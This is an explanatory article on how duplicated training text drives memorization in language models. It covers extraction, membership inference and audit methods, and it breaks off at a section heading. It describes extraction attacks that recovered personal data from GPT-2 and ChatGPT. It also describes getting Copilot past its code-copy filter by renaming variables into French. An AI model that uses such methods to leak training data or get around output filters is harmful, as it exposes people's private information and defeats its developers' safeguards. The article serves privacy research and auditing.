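# Duplicated training documents: memorization, extraction and privacy risk in language models

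## Duplicates, memorization and extraction: the basic ideas

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by adjusting it until it predicts a very large collection of documents, the training set, well. Most of the text comes from the public web, where the same news story, software licence or advertisement can appear on thousands of pages. Language models are far more likely to reproduce these repeated passages word for word than passages that occur once. Many developers therefore remove copies from their training sets, a step called deduplication. This saves computing time and makes the model less likely to reproduce private or copyrighted text.

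### How training works, and why a second copy matters

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Given some text, a model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it. Training tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

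loss = −log [ p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) ]

The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next. At each training step, the software takes a small batch of text, computes the loss, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) slightly to lower the loss on that batch. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the "optimal" solution to next-token prediction is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. Real models memorize far less than that because their training sets are so large.

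Take an invented notice from a village newsletter:

*Marta Lindqvist runs the boat shed at Orrin Point; after six, call her on 555 0142.*

A training step that includes this notice raises the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens. Millions of other English sentences reinforce the same grammar, but only another text with Marta's number reinforces those seven digits. Later steps on unrelated text partly undo the increase in the digits' probability. If a second copy of the notice arrives before the increase has faded, it adds to what remains.

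Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about fictional people and places into the training batches of partly trained versions of OLMo, a model with public training data. They inserted one group of passages ten times unchanged, at intervals of 100 steps. They inserted a second group ten times with new wording each time, and a third group once. The log probability of the fictional facts jumped after each insertion, then fell until the next one. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, had found the same pattern for a random number planted in the training text of a much smaller model. The number became easier to guess each time the model trained on it, and gradually harder to guess in between. Artificial texts of this kind are called canaries.

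The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a modest gain on each token can make the whole passage much more likely. If each of ten tokens has probability 0.5, the model produces the whole sequence about once in a thousand attempts, compared with about once in three at 0.9 per token. A passage can therefore go from almost never appearing to appearing regularly without a dramatic change at any single token, though this arithmetic alone does not explain how fast memorization grows with the number of copies.

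Deduplication removes extra copies from the training set, but it doesn't prevent the repetition that occurs when developers run the whole set through training more than once. Each complete pass is called an epoch. OpenAI trained GPT-2, the model that Carlini and colleagues attacked in their 2020 study, for about 12 epochs, so a page that occurred once in the data still went through training about 12 times.

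### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorized a piece of training text if it stores that specific text and could not produce it from general knowledge of the language. Researchers cannot read memorization directly from the weights, so they infer it from probabilities. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an unusually high probability for a particular training sequence, compared with the probability the model gives to similar text outside the training set. Extraction is narrower and means recovering the training text from the model's outputs. Membership inference means using the model's behaviour to decide whether a given text was in the training set.

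Marta's notice shows how a model can memorize a number that, for practical purposes, nobody can extract. Someone guessing her seven digits blind would be right once in ten million tries. Suppose that a model, prompted with the rest of the notice, gives her real number a probability of one in 100,000 and a local taxi firm's number a higher one. Her number is then a hundred times more probable than chance, which is good evidence of memorization if the model gives no such advantage to numbers that were never in its training set. But a person sampling answers would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing her number once, and would have no obvious way to tell it from the wrong ones.

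Something similar happens with real books. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on *The Da Vinci Code*. Using a later book by the same author for comparison, they judged 68.5% of the text to be memorized, but only 12.3% would come out verbatim within 100,000 queries. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) draw an imperfect but helpful analogy with Google Books, which holds scans of every page but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search previews. They also distinguish extraction, in which the user means to obtain the copy, from regurgitation, in which the copy appears whatever the user intended. For example, a model regurgitates Marta's number if it gives it to a user who only asked for boat storage near Orrin Point.

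Membership inference can succeed where extraction fails. An investigator who already holds the notice can compare its probability with that of similar notices from outside the training set. If the real notice has a clearly higher probability, the investigator can conclude that it was in the training set, even if the model never prints a digit. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) explain in *SoK*, a review of the field, that such a result implies that the model memorized *something* about the text, but does not show precisely what.

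The reverse can also happen. If the notice sits in the middle of a long newsletter that the model has not otherwise memorized, a test that averages over the whole newsletter may find nothing unusual, even though the right prompt still makes the model output the number. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues scored samples in their GPT-2 study by their most predictable stretch of 50 tokens.

A matching output alone also doesn't show that a model memorized a document. Any capable model will repeat Marta's notice if the prompt contains it and asks for a repetition, and models can produce short stock phrases without having trained on the document. The three ideas rely on many of the same methods. *TRAP* (2026) treats definitions of memorization and attacks on privacy as one family of comparisons between the probability a model assigns to the sensitive tokens and some reference. They differ in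 the choice of reference and in how the investigator uses the result.

If an audit validly extracts a text from a model, that text, or something nearly identical, was in the training set. Failing to extract it is very weak evidence that it was absent, since the model may have trained on the text without memorizing it, or may have memorized it but need a different prompt to reproduce it.

### Kinds of copy

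"Duplicate" covers a range of cases, and methods that find one kind can miss another entirely. The table puts Marta's notice through each.

| Kind of copy | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The document or passage occurs again, character for character or token for token | Marta Lindqvist runs the boat shed at Orrin Point; after six, call her on 555 0142. |
| Near-duplicate | A whole document that is almost identical to another | ORRIN GAZETTE, 3 MAY. Marta Lindqvist runs the boat shed at Orrin Point; after six, call her on 555 0142. |
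| Fuzzy duplicate | A passage that matches except for some replaced, inserted or reordered tokens | Marta Lindqvist manages the old boat shed at Orrin Point; call her after six on 555 0142. |
| Format-shifted copy | The same text obtained through another medium or file type, here a poor scan | Marta Lindqvist runs the boat shed at 0rrin Po- int; after s1x, ca11 her on 555 O142. |
| Semantic duplicate | The same meaning in other words or another language | To reach Ms Lindqvist, who looks after Orrin Point's boathouse, ring 555 0142 in the evening. |

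The order is only approximate. A clean PDF of the newsletter may differ from the web page by a few line breaks, while a bad scan may share few unbroken runs of characters with it. A near-duplicate is a whole document, whereas a fuzzy duplicate can be one altered paragraph in two otherwise unrelated documents. The telephone number appears in every row, though the scan gets one character wrong. Rewording a text can remove the match that a deduplication program looks for while leaving the sensitive part intact.

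### Where copies come from

News agencies sell the same story to many outlets, which add their own headers. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found two items in a standard news data set that were identical except that one began "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other "(AP)". Templates produce even more near-duplicates. In C4, a widely used data set of cleaned-up web pages, they found travel pages that differed only in the airports, countries and months. The creators of C4 had already removed repeated paragraphs, yet one cluster of near-duplicates still had 250,933 members, and one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times.

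Licences, terms of use and automated replies recur because people have legal or commercial reasons to repeat them. Books recur because people repost the files. BookCorpus, a collection used to train several early models, contains many exact duplicates. Quotations also copy passages from one work into another. Cooper and colleagues chose a recent novel because Llama could not have trained on it, but then had to remove its repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Mirror sites republish whole collections at new addresses, and a crawler that returns to a site months later collects most of its pages again.

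Comparing whole documents finds only some of the duplication. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) note in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that most web data sets keep only one copy of identical pages, but still repeat quotes, paragraphs and advertisements across different pages. In both data sets they examined, millions of 400-character sequences occurred ten times or more.

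### From planted secrets to duplicated text

The research began with secrets that researchers planted in training data, called canaries. In *The Secret Sharer*, a 2018 preprint presented at a security conference in 2019, Carlini and colleagues added one sentence with an invented social security number to a small set of financial news articles and trained a model of about 600,000 weights on the result. Prompted with the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. The researchers then trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which a US regulator had made public, and extracted three real secrets, including credit card numbers. The models memorized canaries well before they reached their best performance, so the memorization did not depend on training for too long.

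The GPT-2 study (a preprint in 2020, published in 2021) showed that a large model can memorize some of its training text even if, on average, it performs almost as well on new text. Many people had taken that similar performance as a sign that large models were safe. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples, ranked them by how much more probable they were than a reference would suggest, and inspected 1,800. Of these, 604 contained memorized training text, including news headlines, licences, log files and the contact details of 16 private individuals.

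"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" stresses that some of the text extracted from GPT-2 came from a single training document. But that text could still be repeated many times within the document. The paper lists nine random strings that each appeared in only one document, between 10 and 311 times. OpenAI had deduplicated GPT-2's data by document, which does not remove repetition within a document.

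The next two studies examined repetition directly. Lee and colleagues showed that models trained on deduplicated versions of C4 copied much less of their training text when generating without a prompt. Kandpal and colleagues argued that duplication largely explained the success of the GPT-2 attack. They found that models regenerated often-repeated sequences far more often than in proportion to their counts, and that the attack's membership tests did little better than chance on sequences that occurred once. Their case is strong for verbatim text, but they counted only exact copies because the attacker they had in mind wants an exact string. A sequence they counted as occurring once may have had reworded or reformatted versions elsewhere in the data.

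Extraction has since worked on commercial systems as well. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) recovered more than 10,000 memorized examples from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries, including personal information about dozens of people.

### Three different harms

Whether memorization does harm depends on what text the model has memorized. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) gives the harmless example of a model that answers "Providence" when asked for the capital of Rhode Island. Evidence about one kind of harm is a poor guide to other kinds.

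Most of the research measures reproduced text. The harm comes from the wording itself, as when a model prints pages of a copyrighted novel or a confidential memo, and usually only a long match does damage. Removing duplicates from the training data is directly relevant to this risk.

Leaked personal data does harm by linking a person to a fact, and the surrounding words hardly matter. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, describe a model that puts a man's name and telephone number into a sentence that was never in the training set. A search for copied passages would find nothing, but the model would still have disclosed his number. The information does not have to be secret either. The person whose address and telephone number GPT-2 reproduced had posted them online as the contact details for a software project, and Carlini and colleagues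 count their reappearance in an unrelated setting as a privacy violation. Deduplication may not prevent such leaks, because a single remaining copy can be enough. Lee and colleagues say it is not sufficient for material such as bank passwords and medical records, which should not be in training data in the first place.

Wording matters least for dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon, because a model that explains the method in new sentences is as useful to a malicious user as one that recites a manual. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, identical copies raised the probability of the fictional facts faster than paraphrases did, but the models also forgot the copied facts faster, and by the end of the run the two groups were at about the same level. Those were short invented facts rather than technical procedures, so the result only suggests that a developer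 could delete every repeated copy of a dangerous text, leave the paraphrases, and end up with a model that knows much the same things.

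## Testing what a model gives back

Two tests of the same model can give very different estimates of how much it has memorized. The choice of test depends on what the tester can access and which kind of leak matters.

| Test | What the tester needs | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted generation | Samples from the model and a searchable training set | Training text the model writes with no help | Text that needs a particular prompt |
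| Continuation from a training prefix | Training documents and the model's outputs | Passages the model completes word for word | Passages where the model's first choice is wrong at a single token |
| Probabilistic extraction | Training documents and token probabilities | How many attempts a passage would take | Slightly altered copies, unless the tester counts them too |
| Membership inference | The document, token probabilities and similar documents from outside the training set | Signs that the document was in the training set | Whether anyone could extract it |
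| Canaries | Control over the training data | How strongly a training method fixes planted text in the model | Real text that behaves differently from the planted text |

### Generating without a prompt

The simplest test is to let the model write freely and then search the training set for matches. Researchers usually count only matches of at least 50 tokens, because models can often predict shorter runs without having memorized them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured the effect of length by prompting OLMo 2 32B with the openings of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half from the model's training set and half from entries dated after its training data ended. The model wrote the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. At 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and one newer passage,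 which turned out to overlap with the training data.

The search takes the most resources. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) indexed the training data of OLMo 3, a later model in the same series. The index fills 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build. Outsiders usually cannot run such a search, because most developers do not release their training sets. Some researchers compare outputs with a snapshot of the web instead, but a match there does not prove that the page was in the training set.

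### Continuing a training passage

A tester who holds the training documents can give the model the start of a passage and check whether it produces the rest. For Marta's notice, the prompt would end at "call her on", and the tester would check whether the model supplies her number. In most studies the model picks its most probable token at every step, a method called greedy decoding, so the same prompt always gives the same answer.

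Researchers can use this test to estimate how much of a training set is extractable, which they cannot learn from a list of what an attacker found. The 2020 attack on GPT-2 turned up about 600 memorized examples in 40 gigabytes of training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J with passages from its training set, the public Pile dataset, and estimated that at least 1% of it was extractable. The models and training sets differ, but the GPT-2 count is low mainly because the attackers did not know where to look.

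Models reproduce more of their training text when given longer prompts. In the same study, GPT-J completed 33% of the test passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450. The researchers deliberately filled that test set with repeated text, so neither percentage describes the Pile as a whole. An extraction rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt length and how the testers chose the passages.

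Checking only for the expected continuation also undercounts memorization, because a model given the start of one training document may continue with text from another. For passages with 100 copies, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training set.

### Counting the attempts

Greedy decoding can miss a well-memorized passage because of one token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile. For the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation, the model ranked the correct token first. It ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding picked a different token and the output never returned to the original text. With ordinary random sampling, the model produced the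 whole continuation with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six attempts.

Probabilistic extraction measures this chance directly. Let q be the chance of producing the text in one try. The chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. To see the text at least once with probability p, a user needs 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, which gives:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

With q = 0.01 and p = 0.9, the answer is about 230 tries. The tester can calculate q without running them, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to the passage's tokens. This takes a single pass through the model, about as much computation as one greedy test. If a commercial service hides its token probabilities, the tester has to estimate q by sampling.

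Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia 2.8B, while the highest rate for any number of tries was 9.04%. But a user with few tries may extract less than the greedy rate suggests. If success means at least an even chance of seeing the text, the rate matches the greedy one only after more than 17 tries. The greedy test can also rank models in the wrong order. It gave Pythia 1B a higher extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model, although GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of tries.

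Hayes and colleagues deliberately do not recommend values for n and p. A developer might tolerate a stock phrase that appears within three tries, but not a credit card number that appears within 10,000, especially because a thief can check card numbers elsewhere. The results also depend on the sampling settings. This study used a common setting that keeps only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. If any token of a passage falls outside those 40, q is zero and the model will never produce the passage with that setting, though it might with another.

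### Counting close copies

All of the figures so far require an exact match, so they can understate memorization. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that checks every token as the model writes and blocks any that would complete a run of text from the training set. Models still produced recognizable copies by misspelling a word, changing the spacing or writing "&" for "and". The researchers then repeated the continuation test without the filter, and also counted outputs that scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. In the worst case, this doubled the number of passages counted as memorized. They chose the threshold by looking at examples, and warn that it may count too many passages or too few.

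Estimating the probability that a model will produce a close match is harder, because a passage has so many close copies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places. Random sampling avoids listing them all, but if the chance of a close match is one in a thousand, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a way to estimate with less computation how likely a model is to reproduce a passage almost word for word. Their program keeps the 20 or so most probable partial continuations at each step and extends only those. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are within a few edits of the original. The total can miss some copies but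 never overstates the risk, and computing it takes about as much work as generating 20 samples. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produced the exact text with a probability of 14.3%. Including two slightly altered versions raised the total to 35.8%.

In March 2026, researchers reported results for OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it in a single try. Including close copies, as measured by edit distance, raised the share of extractable sequences from 1.42% to 2.57%. Edit distance still misses paraphrases and translations. Some tests, such as the probabilistic one in *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, accept only exact matches.

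### Membership inference

A membership test gives each document a score, such as its average log probability under the model, and classifies it as a member of the training set if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members the test correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUC summarizes the results across all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member.

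AUC can hide a serious leak. Suppose 5% of the members have so many copies in the training set that they outscore every non-member, while the other 95% have the same score distribution as non-members. The AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, barely better than chance, yet an attacker could identify the 5% without error. An audit should therefore also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

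A low false positive rate also matters when most of the documents being tested were not in the training set. If an investigator screens 100,000 documents and only 1,000 were in the training set, a false positive rate of 5% means 4,950 documents are wrongly flagged, while a rate of 0.1% means 99 are. To measure such low rates, the investigator needs thousands of documents that were certainly not in the training set.

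### Finding valid non-members

Extraction tests also need text the model was not trained on, to show how often it produces such text anyway. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails, which Pythia 2.8B was trained on, with 10,000 emails it had not seen, taken from a data set for testing spam filters. For 4.4% of the Enron passages, the model had at least a 90% chance of producing the passage within 500,000 tries, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. This is strong evidence of memorization, but some of the gap may reflect differences in the text, because the two sets of emails come from different sources.

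*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, published in July 2026, turns this comparison into a formal test. Cooper and colleagues count a text as a member if the training set contains it or a near-duplicate, so a valid non-member must have neither an exact copy nor a near-duplicate there. The tester chooses non-members with the same source, format and length as the texts under suspicion, and runs the same procedure on both. A text counts as memorized only if it scores higher than nearly all the non-members. With 5,000 non-members and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it has to beat the fifth-highest non-member score.

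On Wikipedia, this rule counted a ten-token continuation as evidence of memorization only if the model gave it a probability above 0.95. For a 50-token continuation, the threshold was only about one in 110,000, because the model almost never gives that much probability to long passages it has not seen.

Some researchers argue that extraction is unreliable evidence, because models can complete text that was never in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that those studies treated near-duplicates of training text as if they were absent from the training data. The same mistake is easy to make with a deduplicated training set, where altered versions of a passage may remain after its exact copies are removed.

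Poorly chosen non-members can bias the test in either direction. If they include hidden near-duplicates, the threshold rises and the test misses real memorization. If they are harder to predict than the suspected texts, the threshold falls and the test flags text the model hasn't memorized. The paper also uses the term "extractable memorization" only for text that passes the test and that the model would almost certainly produce within a realistic number of tries. Most of the memorized text in *The Da Vinci Code* fails the second condition.

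### Canaries and exposure

A developer who controls the training data can avoid the search for non-members by planting canaries. If the canary is a random number in a fixed sentence, all the numbers that the developer did not choose serve as non-members. The developer ranks every possible number by the probability that the trained model gives it, with the most probable first, and calculates the canary's exposure:

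exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a set of news articles. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and the planted one ranked first, so its exposure was log₂(10⁹), or about 30. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 20. A number in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, which indicates no memorization.

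A canary can have high exposure even when the model is unlikely to produce it. This model gave the whole sentence a probability of only about one in 25,000. But the next most likely version, which differed by one digit, was about 15 times less probable, so an attacker able to compare probabilities would guess the right number first.

Canaries work well for comparing training methods. In the same paper, two methods produced models of nearly equal accuracy, but one model memorized canaries much more strongly, enough to make a canary extractable after nine copies. To check a deduplication program, a developer could plant canaries in varying numbers of exact and altered copies before running it, then see which ones the trained model has memorized. But developers can't add canaries to a finished model, and models may not memorize random digits the same way they memorize ordinary prose.

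### What a model can leak and what it tends to leak

Prompting a model with text from a training document shows what it can reproduce, but most users never type such a prompt. Barmina and colleagues distinguish this ability from a model's tendency to reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. They tested three models with public training data, drawing about 10,000 samples per setting, and counted outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training set.

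When prompted with everyday sentences, models produced such a match in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs. The rate was 1.4% to 2.8% for new sentences from sources that resembled the training data, and 9.0% to 13.6% for actual training prefixes. With no prompt, it ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, depending on the model and the training set. Most of the long unprompted matches were repeated boilerplate, such as licences, code and page templates.

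A training-prefix test does not set an upper limit on what a model will copy unprompted, and a low copying rate on everyday sentences does not show that a particular document is safe. Developers should test with ordinary prompts to learn how often ordinary users will receive copied text, and with training prefixes and many tries if they are worried about attackers. The study used controlled sentences rather than a sample of real requests, so its percentages are only a rough guide to everyday use.

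### Errors that spoil a test

Counting stock phrases as memorized is a common error. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares the probability of a continuation after its own prefix with its average probability after 5,000 random prefixes. If the two are similar, it treats the continuation as common text. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an ordinary extraction test would label memorized counted as common text by this measure. The share was highest for four-token names such as "United States of America". Even in a set of 50-token continuations that each followed their prefix only once in the Pile, about 40% counted as common text.

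Their measure may miss memorized duplicates. If a licence paragraph appears in thousands of different documents, the model is likely to give it a high probability after many prefixes, so the measure may exclude it as common text even if the model memorized it word for word. Auditors should therefore review the excluded text.

Another error is to test a model only against the deduplicated training set. That set no longer shows which passages once had hundreds of copies, and those passages are the most likely to still have altered copies in it. When Carlini and colleagues tested models trained on deduplicated versions of C4, they took their prompts from the original C4 and grouped them by their original number of copies. The most repeated passages were still the easiest to extract, which a random sample from the deduplicated data would probably have missed.

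Testers also make a mistake when they treat a chat model's refusal as proof that it has not memorized a text, because the model can still contain text that a refusal or an output filter hides from the user. Ippolito and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, with its option to block copies of public code switched on. Copilot stopped when they asked it to continue a famous function from the video game Quake, but it wrote out the rest after they translated the variable names into French. ChatGPT also output thousands of memorized passages under attack, despite its training as a chat assistant.

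Results from the underlying model may not hold for the chat version. Barmina and colleagues tested only models without chat training, and say that such training could make a model more or less likely to copy. A developer should therefore test both versions. An outsider who gets nothing but refusals learns only that those prompts failed.

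## How much each extra copy adds

On average, a language model reproduces a passage far more than twice as often if the training set contains two copies of it instead of one. The size of the effect depends on whether the model writes freely or continues a prompt, how large the model and training set are, and when in training the copies appear.

### Copies and free generation

Kandpal and colleagues measured the effect in models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, trained on either OpenWebText, a 39-gigabyte collection of web pages, or C4, which is about 20 times larger. They counted the exact copies of each 100-character passage in the training data. They then had each model generate a large amount of text without a prompt, and counted how often each training passage appeared in it. To compare models trained on different amounts of data, they scaled the output counts to an amount of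 text equal to the training set.

A model that replayed random pieces of its training data would write a passage with ten copies ten times in that amount of output. The real models wrote training passages much less often, and hardly ever wrote passages with one copy. But on average, they wrote a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one.

On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, a straight line with slope s means that the rate grows as the number of copies raised to the power s:

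rate = c × copies^s

s = log(1,000) / log(10) = 3

A slope of 1 would mean the rate is proportional to the number of copies. With a slope of 3, doubling the copies multiplies the rate by 2³ = 8, and halving them cuts it to an eighth. The slope of 3 comes from comparing 1 copy with 10, so it is a rough summary of the curve and may not hold at 500 copies.

The curve kept its shape when the researchers counted longer or shorter passages. Using a larger model or a sampling method that favours probable tokens produced more training text overall, but in every setting the models rarely reproduced passages with few copies in the training data.

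Kandpal and colleagues also tested extra epochs, though only in the 117-million-weight model. Doubling the epochs roughly tripled regeneration at every level of duplication, compared with the eightfold rise from doubling the copies. Both changes double the number of times the model trains on the passage. One difference is that extra epochs also repeat all the other text, so the passage's share of the training text stays the same. The gap may therefore mean that a passage's share matters as well as how many times the model trains on it.

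These figures are averages over many passages, so they do not give the odds for any one text. Suppose 1,000 passages have ten copies each, and a model writes one of them 1,000 times and the rest never. The average is one appearance per passage, even though no passage appeared exactly once. If Marta's notice gained nine copies, its chance of appearing might rise by much more than a thousandfold or hardly at all, depending on how predictable its wording is and when the model trained on it. The curve also covers only text generated without a prompt, and a prompt containing the first half of the notice would make the rest much easier to extract.

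### Copies and prompted extraction

Carlini and colleagues' 2022 study tested the prompted case on the four GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million weights to 6 billion in the largest, GPT-J. They grouped passages from the Pile by length and by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, with 1,000 passages in each group. They ran the continuation test with greedy decoding on the last 50 tokens of each passage.

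The share of passages they extracted grew in a log-linear way:

share extracted = a + b × log(copies)

Each doubling of the number of copies therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, whereas on the free-generation curve each doubling multiplies the rate. Model size and prompt length followed the same pattern. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points, and for GPT-J each doubling of the prompt length added about 10. The test set was deliberately rich in repeated text, so the trends matter more than the absolute rates.

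To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, common phrases and repeated tokens.

The relation between model size and extraction held within each model family but not across families. Meta's OPT model with 66 billion weights reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. OPT's training data only partly overlapped with the Pile, and Meta had deduplicated it. Carlini and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered because they had no access to that data. A developer can use the log-linear relation to predict how much of the same data a larger version of the same model will reproduce, but the relation is a poor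 basis for comparing two companies' models.

The pattern may extend beyond human language. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) planted canaries in DNA sequences at set repetition rates and report in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* that the same scaling relations hold for models trained on those sequences.

### Why the two curves differ

To write a passage without a prompt, a model has to begin it and then finish it:

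p(passage) = p(opening) × p(rest | opening)

A test that supplies the true opening removes the first factor. To reproduce Marta's notice without that opening, a model would first have to start writing about a boat shed at Orrin Point, out of everything it could write about. Extra copies make both this start and the continuation more likely.

The two tests also respond to different changes. If extra copies raise the probability of a continuation from one in a billion to one in a million, free generation of the passage becomes at least a thousand times more frequent, though still rare, while greedy decoding fails both before and after. If the probability instead rises from 60% to 90%, greedy decoding succeeds both times, so the extraction rate does not change. The share of passages extracted also cannot exceed 100%, so the log-linear rise must eventually flatten. Figures from one curve cannot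 generally be converted into figures on the other.

### What copy counts leave out

Both studies counted copies in existing data, where repeated text often differs in kind from other text. Licences, page templates and lists of numbers recur a great deal and are also easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem with T5, a family of models trained to fill in missing tokens. T5 completed passages with 138 to 158 copies more reliably than passages with 159 to 196. They found that most passages in the first group were mainly blank space.

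Experiments confirm that the kind of text affects memorization even when the number of copies is the same. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training Pythia models and inserted new web passages at fixed intervals. They also inserted versions of the same passages with the tokens in random order. When both kinds of text appeared equally often, all but one of the models they compared memorized longer stretches of the ordinary text than of the shuffled text. If repeated passages are on average more predictable, a curve drawn from existing data will overstate the effect of extra copies, because some of that effect is due to predictability.

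Both studies counted only exact matches, so altered copies could also make the published curve look steeper than the true one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a typical passage with one exact copy has no altered versions, while one with ten exact copies has 90. The model is then trained on the second passage 100 times instead of 10. If altered copies count as much as exact ones, a thousandfold rise in regeneration corresponds to a hundredfold rise in exposure, not a tenfold one, and the slope falls from 3 to 1.5. Nobody knows how large the error is in OpenWebText or C4.

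### A controlled test

Choosing the number of copies at random avoids these problems. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this with a set of models built to study memorization. They collected book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, chats and test questions, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (some smaller sets used only 0, 1, 16 and 256). They then removed 7,540 training documents that overlapped with these texts, so that the counts would be right. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and for each one trained a matching model without the insertions. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

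Because the number of copies was random, easy texts were as likely as difficult ones to land at each level. The texts assigned zero copies also make ideal non-members, since they differ from the inserted ones only by chance. Researchers can balance the groups even more closely. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) uses 12 groups of 2,810 book excerpts, with 1 to 128 exposures, and balances them by how predictable each excerpt was to another model.

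The table gives the AUC of a simple membership test based on model loss for the Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens. The passages come from little-read books and the questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Test questions, 1B model | Test questions, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.499 | 0.529 |
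| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.575 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The test does little better than guessing at one copy but separates members from non-members almost perfectly at 256. It needs fewer copies with the larger model. On book passages, it scores the same on the 8B model at 16 copies as on the 1B model at 64. A limit on copies that looks safe in a small trial model may therefore be too high for the full-sized one.

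The number of copies at which memorization becomes detectable also depends on the measure. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens had detectably lower loss on Wikipedia passages with four copies than on unseen passages, but verbatim continuation showed a difference only from 16 copies. Wei and colleagues also found that a version of the 1B model with more layers, but roughly the same total number of weights, memorized slightly more.

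The 1B models showed no noticeable difference in how easily they memorized popular and obscure books, and the 8B models showed only a slight one. The researchers had expected popular books to be easier to memorize because other web pages discuss and quote them.

### Larger training sets

On nearly every task, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion when the number of copies was the same. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. It may be because the copies are further apart in the longer run. A text with 256 copies appears about once every 190 training steps in the shorter run and once every 930 in the longer one, so the model trains on about five times as much other text between copies.

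One study recommends dilution, which means enlarging the training set, as a complement to deduplication. Its experiment held the number of copies fixed while the training set grew, however, and that rarely happens on the web. A crawl five times as large will usually contain more copies of a popular licence or news story, perhaps five times as many. Dilution works best for a text with no copies in the added data, such as a private document that leaked onto one site. A developer who wants to rely on it should count the copies again after enlarging the training set.

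### When the copies arrive

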